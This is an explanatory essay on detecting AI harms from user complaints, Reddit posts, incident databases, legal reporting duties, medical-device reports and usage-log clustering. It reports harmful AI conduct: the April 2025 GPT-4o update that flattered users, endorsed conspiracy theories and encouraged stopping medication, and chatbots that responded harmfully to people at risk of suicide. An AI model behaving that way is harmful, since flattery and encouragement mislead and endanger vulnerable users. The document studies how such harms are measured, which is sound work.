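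The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer can fix the problems it finds but can keep quiet about them. An outsider can publish them but may run out of money. Whoever runs the scheme decides who may report. In one example from Dai and colleagues, the reports on an AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments come from the healthcare workers who use it. A patient whose notes contain a mistake would depend on one of those workers to notice it.

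### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

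Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results. It had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, so a user who enjoyed the flattery would have counted as satisfied.

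The people who complained online could explain what was wrong. They posted conversations in which the model endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged someone to stop taking medication. OpenAI later thanked them but said it had acted on internal signals as well as user feedback, so it isn't clear how much the public posts contributed. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter worked as a crude way of combining reports, because they showed that many users had the same problem.

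Sycophancy was also easy to publicise, because it affected people whatever they used ChatGPT for and anyone could produce a funny or alarming example in a minute. If a model gave poor answers only to speakers of one dialect, far fewer people would notice, and their examples might mean nothing to everyone else.

Dai and colleagues compare the rollback with Reddit threads from about the same time, where people described severe mental health crises that seemed to involve ChatGPT. Many of the crises had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. The threads led to articles in major publications, but by their account OpenAI did not respond as decisively as it had with the rollback. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the problem was probably harder to fix than one bad update. They also suspect that a series of personal stories looked less like evidence of a fault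 in the system, though two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### What people think is worth posting

A monitor can find some slower problems by analysing many posts together. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about using it for therapy began to increase soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. A statistical alarm that checked new posts every day could have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, six months before the rollback. This is weaker evidence than a warning issued at the time would have been, because the researchers ran the alarm on old posts and already knew how events had turned out.

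The number of posts on a topic is a poor guide to how common it is. On r/ChatGPT, the share of posts about programming fell over the three years. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* suggests that programming with ChatGPT may have become so routine that people no longer thought it worth posting about, or that they may have moved to specialist forums. A monitor who relied on these posts could conclude that a benefit was disappearing when it had become ordinary.

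Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, covered far more of Reddit. They used a language model to select 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million written between January 2025 and June 2026, though a manual check suggested that about 30% of these were not really about AI harms. They then had the model sort the posts into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, which revealed harms that an expert-made list had missed, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. The largest subcategory of algorithmic bias was the treatment of gig workers, some of whom have their own forums on Reddit.

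None of the 47 subcategories is specifically about welfare decisions. Some topics came up too rarely to get a subcategory, and Rowe and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Pensioners in Haryana are unlikely to describe their missing payments on Reddit, so the absence of such posts is weak evidence about how often payments go missing.

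### Few harms or few reports

In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 posts in the ChatGPT forum complained about the new model or related changes. Dai and colleagues found that at least 406 of these (30%) involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT, although an industry study had found that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social-emotional issues. They see the difference as some evidence that the change strongly affected these users. But people who are attached to a chatbot may be more likely to join a forum about it and complain there, and the posts cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

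The same uncertainty applies to low numbers. If a regulator receives 30 complaints, there may have been 300 harms of which people reported 10%, or 50 harms of which they reported 60%. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw, 2024) addresses this problem in US colleges' counts of reported assaults. The counts alone can't distinguish a college with many assaults and little reporting from one with few assaults and a lot of reporting, so Bradshaw also uses national crime statistics as a "tiebreaker".

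AI monitors seldom have comparable statistics, and even the denominator can be hard to choose. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes complaints about ChatGPT that the outlet obtained from the US Federal Trade Commission, including some about mental illness. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then. Dividing the complaints by 700 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because more than half of those users must have lived outside the United States, and most of the others had probably never thought of complaining to a trade regulator about a chatbot.

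### How duplicate reports reveal the reporting rate

When several people can report the same problem, duplicate reports help show how readily people report. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) use this in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* to study the phone lines and apps through which residents tell a city about fallen trees or potholes. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the city can then count how many more arrive before it deals with the problem. Frequent duplicates suggest that people in the area report problems quickly and that few go unreported for long.

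The method assumes that reports of a problem arrive independently at a constant average rate, $\lambda$. If the problem lasts for time $T$, the number of reports $M$ follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(M=m) = \frac{(\lambda T)^m e^{-\lambda T}}{m!}$$

The average wait for the first report is $1/\lambda$. Nobody knows when the problem began, so the city cannot measure this wait directly. Instead, it starts the clock for problem $i$ at the first report, $s_i$, and stops it at $e_i$, when an inspector arrives or a fixed time limit runs out. If $\tilde{M}_i$ is the number of further reports in that period, the estimated reporting rate is the total number of duplicates divided by the total time observed:

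$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{M}_i}{\sum_i (e_i - s_i)}$$

$\tilde{M}_i$ excludes the first report, because a problem with no reports would not be in the data. The count also depends on the end point. If counting always stopped just before the second report, the number of duplicates would always be zero.

Suppose two cities each have a chatbot that answers questions about local rules, and each has learned of 50 different wrong answers. Both take an average of 10 days after the first report to correct an answer, which gives a total of 500 days in which duplicate reports could arrive. The first city receives 100 duplicates, or 0.2 per wrong answer per day, so a wrong answer typically goes unreported for 5 days. The second receives 25, or 0.05 per wrong answer per day, which implies a typical delay of 20 days.

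A monitor could estimate how many errors nobody reported if it also assumed that a routine update replaces every answer after 30 days. The chance that a wrong answer gets no report before then is $e^{-\lambda \times 30}$, which is 0.2% in the first city and 22% in the second. The second city would then have about 64 errors in total, including the 50 known ones, while the first city would have found almost all of its errors.

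This estimate would still be too low if some wrong answers concern questions that hardly anyone asks. Those errors would rarely be among the 50, so the reporting rate calculated from the 50 would be too high for them. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating separate rates for different kinds of incident, but they can only distinguish kinds using information that the city records.

### Street trees in New York and potholes in Chicago

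Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees between June 2017 and June 2020. After removing some requests, including those the city had not inspected and repeat reports by the same caller, they had 81,638 incidents. The table compares the five boroughs. Its last column adjusts for the type and seriousness of the problem, with 1 as the average of the boroughs.

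| Borough | Reports per incident | Median days to inspection | Relative reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 1.12 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Staten Island | 1.33 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Bronx | 1.48 | 6.8 | 0.95 |
| Queens | 1.31 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Brooklyn | 1.67 | 8.7 | 0.7 |

Manhattan had the fewest reports per incident but the highest reporting rate, because inspectors arrived before many duplicates could accumulate. Brooklyn had the most reports per incident and the lowest reporting rate. Someone who counted duplicates without dividing by time would have concluded that Brooklyn's residents were the quickest to report.

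Differences between neighbourhoods were larger. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported similar problems at about three times the rate of residents of Queens. Reporting rates were higher in areas with denser, richer or whiter populations, or with more college graduates. An increase of one standard deviation in the white share of the population was associated with a 5.8% higher reporting rate. These are correlations, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to know the causes. In Chicago, they analysed 949,352 requests to the departments responsible for roads and water, and again found large differences between areas. Population density and the Black share of the population correlated with reporting rates in the same direction as in New York, but some other characteristics did not.

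The researchers checked their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which damaged thousands of trees in New York on 4 August 2020. Because they knew when the damage occurred, they could measure how long people took to report each tree. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay. Across the groups, the average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. The correlation for individual incidents was only 0.20, which is not surprising because how soon someone reports a particular tree is largely a matter of chance.

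The check supports the method's averages, but it includes only damage that someone reported within ten days, so it cannot show how much damage nobody reported. It also leaves some doubt about the comparison between boroughs, because the estimated rates are highest where inspectors arrive soonest, which could partly be an effect of the method. If most duplicates arrive in the first few days, a short observation period will produce a higher daily rate even when residents behave the same way. The storm groups mix different areas with different kinds of damage, so the strong correlation does not rule this out.

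### AI harms that nobody else can report

The method used by Liu and colleagues needs duplicate reports from people who encounter the same problem separately, and they say that it does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in someone's flat. It could work for some AI failures in public view, such as a delivery robot that blocks a pavement or a city chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong answer. But a stopped pension, a refused loan or a rejected job application usually affects one person, and nobody else is in a position to report it.

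Dhuli Chand's relatives went to government offices at least ten times about his pension. Counting these visits as ten independent reports would suggest that people in Haryana report wrongly stopped pensions very quickly, when one family was not getting an answer. If the monitor removed the repeats, as Liu and colleagues did, there would be one report and no duplicates.

Conversations with chatbots are often private in the same way. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that researchers who send test prompts to a model can miss harms that develop through a user's interactions with a personalised tool. Another user can't confirm such a harm either, because their conversation will have gone differently.

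A monitor could instead treat the fault as the incident and each victim's complaint as a duplicate. Suppose a matching rule confuses people who have similar names, and ten of them complain. Their complaints show that the fault exists and may be enough to get it fixed. But they could come from ten victims who all complained or from 1,000 victims of whom 1% did. The number of complaints depends on both how many victims there are and how willing they are to complain, so the monitor still can't tell how many people the fault affected.

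### Testing whether a group is overrepresented

A monitor who cannot estimate reporting rates may still learn something from who reports. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. If a group makes up 10% of loan applicants but 20% of the people who report unfair refusals, its members may be unfairly refused more often, or they may be more likely to report it.

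Write $\mu_G$ for the group's share of reports and $\mu_G^0$ for its share of the population. Let $\rho_G$ be the number of reports per harm in the group, and $\rho$ the same ratio for the whole population. The relative risk, $RR_G$, is the group's harm rate divided by the overall harm rate. These quantities are related as follows:

$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0} = RR_G \times \frac{\rho_G}{\rho}$$

The monitor can observe the left-hand side but not the two terms on the right. Suppose, however, that the monitor is willing to assume that the group files at most $b$ times as many reports per harm as the population does. If the group's share of reports is at least $\beta$ times its share of the population, then:

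$$RR_G \geq \frac{\beta}{b}$$

In Dai and colleagues' example, no group makes over 25% more reports per harm than average, so $b$ is 1.25. If the test finds a group whose share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, its true relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, which means the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

The monitor can repeat the test whenever a new report arrives. Repeating an ordinary significance test this often would eventually flag a group by chance. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which set a stricter standard to allow for the repeated checks and the number of groups. In their experiments, they aimed for at most a 10% chance of ever wrongly concluding that any group was overrepresented by a factor of $\beta$.

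They first applied the tests to reports that COVID-19 vaccination had caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later research established that the risk was concentrated among young men. Run on the VAERS reports in order of arrival, one test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, with $\beta$ set to 2. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Across three versions of the test and three values of $\beta$, the date for the older group ranged from 22 February to 20 April.

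These are impressively small numbers of reports, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers already knew to look at myocarditis, though doctors had also raised concerns about it in early 2021. Vaccine manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events to VAERS, so the data did not depend entirely on reports from patients. Government vaccination records also supplied the population shares, at least approximately.

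The other experiment used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated the reports. The harm was being refused a loan despite having healthy finances, measured by debt relative to income. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 refused applicants at three large lenders and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They tried three patterns of reporting: everyone who was refused a loan complained, people with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, or people with healthy finances were the least likely to complain.

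With $\beta$ at 1.2, the test that had flagged the young men after 61 reports needed 403 to 638 reports on average to flag its first group. That group's true relative risk averaged about 1.65 to 1.7, so the test was finding groups that really did suffer more refusals. A faster test that is only approximately valid was less reliable. In one setting, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05.

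In all three patterns, though, the chance of reporting depended only on a person's finances. Refused applicants with healthy finances were equally likely to complain, whatever their race, sex or age. The experiment therefore did not try the test on a group whose members suffer more harm and are less likely to report it.

### Ten thousand decisions again

The poorly recorded people in the earlier example of 10,000 decisions are such a group. The system harms 15% of them, compared with 7% of everyone, so their relative risk is 2.1. Suppose the 270 recorded harms reach the monitor as individual reports.

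| | Well-recorded people | Poorly recorded people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 80% | 20% |
| Share of reports | 89% | 11% |
| Share of reports ÷ share of population | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Reports per harm, relative to average | 1.56 | 0.26 |
| True relative risk | 0.71 | 2.14 |

The poorly recorded group makes up 20% of the population but only 11% of the reports, so a test for overrepresentation should never flag it, however many reports the monitor collects. If the monitor set $\beta$ at 1.05 and collected enough reports, the test would flag the well-recorded group, which the system harms less than average.

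The bound still holds. The well-recorded group files 1.56 times as many reports per harm as average, so the correct value of $b$ is 1.56, and the bound implies only that the group's relative risk is at least 1.05/1.56, or about 0.67. The mistake would be assuming that $b$ is close to 1. With a sound value of $b$, a flag can be good evidence that a group suffers more harm, but the lack of a flag is not evidence that it doesn't.

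The poorly recorded group's share of the reports would match its 20% share of the population if its members reported 20% of their harms instead of 10%. If they still reported only 10%, the system would have to harm 30% of them, six times the rate in the other group, for the shares to match.

The monitor also needs to know which group each reporter belongs to. Dai and colleagues could not test for racial differences in myocarditis because the VAERS data did not include race.

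## Incident databases built from news and official reports

A complaint usually stays with the organisation that receives it, but if a journalist writes about the case, the case may also enter a public database of AI incidents. Two of the best-known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors check articles that people send in, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects news automatically.

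### How entries get in

In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, drawn from 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, although some search for them. Contributions were even more concentrated in May 2024, when four named people had submitted about half of the database's 657 incidents (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*).

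With so few contributors, one person's interests can change the counts. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and suggested that this might reflect the choices of a small team of editors. In the same paper, one prolific submitter reported stopping the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

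The OECD monitor starts from a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident if AI contributed to actual harm, a hazard if it plausibly could have, or neither. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

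Many of these entries are not separate events. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit that begins months later will probably become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had responded harmfully to someone at risk of suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. For 2024, eight entries yielded one case.

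The AIID has fewer duplicates, but some of its entries cover many victims. In the same search, a language model estimated that 12 matching AIID entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Two entries accounted for nearly all of these harms. One was about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. A monitor could report 3, 12, 77 or 110,025 cases for the same year, depending on which database it used and what it counted.

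### Which harms get in

Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include a case in which an American chatbot says something shocking, the exchange goes viral and the company issues a statement. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. They did not measure how often databases include either kind of case, but other studies have found skews in the directions they describe.

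Richards and colleagues report that the AIID's articles are almost exclusively in English. Another database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), attributed 424 of its 905 entries (47%) to the United States and 21 (2%) to India in May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene. India has over four times as many people, and a single Indian state had stopped tens of thousands of pensions in error. Americans may use more AI products, which would explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

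News outlets also differ in the AI risks they cover. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI from six countries for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. American outlets on the right wrote most about malicious uses of AI, while those on the left wrote most about its social, economic and environmental effects.

Large technology companies were involved in 35% of the 962 AIID incidents that Richards and colleagues examined. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor and counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the 1,901 incidents the researchers could compare with companies' filings to the US financial regulator. That percentage leaves out private companies and public agencies, so the five companies'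 share of all incidents must be much lower. These companies also have billions of users between them, so some concentration would occur even if journalists covered every company equally.

Richards and colleagues judged that 34% of recorded incidents harmed someone who was vulnerable, for example because of poverty or age. The databases could still underrecord harm to vulnerable people, who may suffer a much larger share of it.

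The type of harm matters as well as the victim. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. They labelled each incident with at most one type of harm to the individual child. Sexualisation was the most common, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction or compulsive use had 79, and desensitisation, also on their list, had none.

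Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation is a bigger problem than dependency. When pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, there were images, identifiable victims and a school that reporters could question. A child who gradually comes to rely on a chatbot for company may never experience anything that a newspaper could report as an event.

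### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

Police can use facial recognition to compare a suspect's picture with a photo database and get the names of people who look similar. *More than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 people whom American police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested since 2019 after a false match. Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of these people and campaigns for restrictions on the technology, but their list gives names, places and dates that others can check.

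Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, had never been to Maryland when military police found in June 2021 that she was wanted there for bank fraud. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the real suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and sent back Williams's name. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges. The ACLU publicised her case in April 2026, almost five years after her arrest.

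Official records would have been little help in finding this case. The investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified Williams, without saying who ran the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation. According to Yu and Wessler, the police then concealed the technology's role from the court when applying for a warrant. A researcher who searched the warrant applications for the words "facial recognition" would have missed her case. The police departments' search logs might not have included it either, since the search took place elsewhere.

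Other cases became public through lawsuits and journalism. Robert Williams sued the Detroit police in 2021 with the ACLU's help. Robert Dillon sued in Florida in 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* mentions that the press had revealed another Florida case the week before. The man in that case had spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

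Many of the known errors were also unusually easy to disprove. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the suspect was not. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man police wanted. At least four of the people misidentified lived far from the crime. Someone of the right height who lived nearby and had no alibi would find it much harder to show that the match was false, and might never learn about the match at all. If that person pleaded guilty, the case would count as a success for the technology.

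Most of the known victims are Black, which is consistent with studies that found higher false match rates for people of colour. But 14 cases found in this way can't show how large the racial disparity in arrests is.

Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the evidence whether the risk was rising. The ACLU lists two arrests in 2024, while an estimate produced by running a language model on the AIID's entries for that year was between 15 and 71 victims. The number of searches is just as uncertain. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 by April 2023, but there is no systematic count of searches by state and local police, who do most of them.

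### Separating harm from exposure

A rising number of incidents can mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people are using it or that journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method to distinguish the first two. The monitor begins with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count and over what period. The monitor then estimates total harm, $H$, and exposure, $E$, in two periods and calculates the change in harm per exposure:

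$$\frac{H_2/E_2}{H_1/E_1} = \frac{H_2/H_1}{E_2/E_1}$$

A problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. The estimates behind these labels can come from an authoritative count, a combination of partial sources, or experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the monitor should give no answer.

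Their main example is conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is the chatbot encouraging these thoughts or failing to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
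| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Conversations of this kind were a little over half as likely to go wrong in 2025 as in 2024, but there were three times as many of them. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the problem as mitigating, with medium confidence, and stress that total harm still increased. Someone who looked only at the second row would wrongly conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous.

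Almost nothing in the table comes from incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the 18% in the United States, and scaled that number up to include other chatbots. They then applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To estimate the harm, they used OpenAI's evaluations of its own models, which implied that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

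The harm estimates are exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so an error in the 0.15% would change both rows by the same proportion and leave the 0.56 unchanged. The fall depends on the response shares and on how conversations were spread over 2025. OpenAI measured those shares on conversations it considered challenging, so the 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. Harm could still have fallen even if both estimates are wrong.

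Applying OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot is a bigger assumption. Suppose ChatGPT handled 60% of the conversations in 2025 and improved as estimated, while its competitors kept responding badly 60% of the time. Then there would have been about 5.3 million harmful conversations, and harm per exposure would have fallen only to 73% of its 2024 level. Harm could also have risen for one group even if the average fell. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, who are drawn to services that let them talk to invented characters, and OpenAI's data do not cover those services.

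Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation to allow for errors in the estimates. It gave "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%. These weights are a poor guide to how likely each answer is, because the simulation varied harm and exposure independently even though one had been calculated from the other.

### When reporting changes over time

The method compares two periods partly because a constant bias should not distort a trend, which is also how Reinhart and Tibshirani defended their COVID-19 survey. If a database records a share $r$ of all harms, the change in its count is:

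$$\frac{r_2 H_2}{r_1 H_1} = \frac{r_2}{r_1} \times \frac{H_2}{H_1}$$

The count therefore shows the true change in harm only if $r$ stays the same.

The chatbot example gives a rough test. Matching entries in the AIID rose from two to 12 while exposure tripled, which would imply that harm per exposure doubled and the problem was getting worse instead of better. The OECD monitor's raw entries rose from eight to 77, which would imply that harm per exposure more than tripled. With duplicates removed, the monitor's individual cases rose from one to three, which would imply no change. These numbers are tiny, and the databases mostly contain deaths and lawsuits, which could follow a different trend from bad responses. Even so, the contradictory results give no reason to think that $r$ was stable.

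In November 2024 the OECD switched its incident monitor from older machine-learning methods to language models for deciding what counts as an incident. It is relabelling earlier entries with the new method, but until it finishes, differences between entries from before and after the switch could reflect the change of method. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage while others declined or came and went. These shifts could reflect changes in media attention, in the harms themselves, or in both, and the coverage alone is not enough to tell which.

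Company filings changed even faster. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether a company had disclosed the relevant type of risk before an incident or in its next filing. The share of incidents with no such disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure rose across many types of risk after ChatGPT's release, so a monitor who counted disclosed risks would have seen an apparent surge in AI danger, partly because companies had changed what they wrote.

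A trend in news-based counts is most believable when it is too large for a change in reporting to explain. In the chatbot case, a 44% drop in the reporting rate would be enough to produce a fall to 0.56 of the earlier level, even if safety had not improved.

### What legal duties to report add

A law that specifies which incidents must be reported can make counts more comparable. In the United States, companies that operate self-driving vehicles must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, whether or not the press covers them. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles. Some crashes have more than one report, and the 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated.

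The general laws on AI are much less useful to an outside monitor. The EU AI Act, which phases in its duties over several years, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73) and providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office (Article 55). The Act does not require authorities to combine or publish these reports. Mengesha and colleagues add that its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

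Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. This analysis could uncover harms that nobody has complained about, but the Act doesn't specify how providers should analyse the data.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply only to a few companies that develop the most advanced models. Their incident-reporting rules cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, but would not cover a wrongly refused benefit or loan. Neither law requires public disclosure of the reports. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with AI-specific incident-reporting rules.

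US securities law requires companies to publicly disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for 2% of incidents involving harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings covered the first type of risk but not the second.

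The standard behind these percentages was lenient, since a general warning about the right type of risk counted as disclosure. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

### Reports on AI medical devices

For decades, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals have had to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 AI devices and found 943 reports about them between 2010 and 2023.

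Two product codes, which are FDA device categories, accounted for 63% of the reports. One was for a system that identifies microbes in patient samples, and the other was for a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone. The top four codes accounted for 82%. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but this is inconsistent with their breakdown by code. Four devices could belong to at most four codes, so they could account for at most 82% of the reports.

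A large number of reports does not show that a device is dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that there are no data on how often people use each device, and that the two manufacturers may be more conscientious about reporting. The reports are also often incomplete. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Only two reports concerned deaths, and neither reporter indicated that the device was to blame.

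Most AI medical devices have no reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 826 appeared in neither source, including 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled.

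The reports are still informative, since 27% of devices with a report or notice had a recall, compared with 3% of those without one. Part of that difference arises because a safety notice may itself announce a recall. Ren and colleagues searched by manufacturer and device name, so they could have missed reports that used a different name.

Of the 903 devices, 692 were for radiology, where a fault can go unnoticed. If the software misses a tumour and the radiologist does too, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later with no reason to suspect the earlier scan, and the hospital would have no malfunction to report. Some faults may have been found before they hurt anyone, and in those cases the lack of reports would be good news.

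## What developers see in usage logs

Complaints and news reports depend on someone speaking up. A chatbot's developer also has the conversations themselves on its servers, including those in which the chatbot helped and those in which the user never noticed a mistake. But there are far too many conversations for staff to read, and people write things to a chatbot that they would not want a stranger to see.

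### From conversations to clusters

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to find general patterns in conversations without people reading them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). Clio first extracts features, called facets, from each conversation in a sample. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns, but for others, such as the topic, Claude reads the conversation and writes a short summary.

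Another model then converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for summaries that have similar meanings. An algorithm uses these numbers to sort the conversations into clusters, and Claude uses examples from each cluster to write a title and description. A large sample can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy, which lets an analyst move from a broad category such as academic research to a narrow one such as cancer immunology. The analyst can also check how another facet, such as language, varies across clusters.

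Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Clio has four privacy safeguards. Anthropic instructs Claude to leave out private information when it summarises a conversation, and again when it describes a cluster. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information, including anything that would identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

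Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside groups used it in the spring of 2026 to run their own studies. One group was at Stanford, another was at Oxford, and the third was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The basic design is the same, but the system merges some clusters that are too small to release separately, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, because privacy testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

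### What a minimum size removes

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems like Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a month and gives dangerous advice about a particular drug in 10,000 of them. If the developer samples 250,000 conversations, or one in 400, the sample would contain about 25 with the dangerous advice. A cluster of these would fall below the minimum, so the developer would not see it. The mistake would have to be twice as common to have an even chance of reaching 50 conversations in the sample.

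A sample of a million would include about 100 of the conversations, enough to keep the cluster, but a minimum cluster size of 200 would remove it again. The 25 conversations might also end up in a larger cluster about medicines. They would then count towards the results, but the cluster's description might not mention the mistake.

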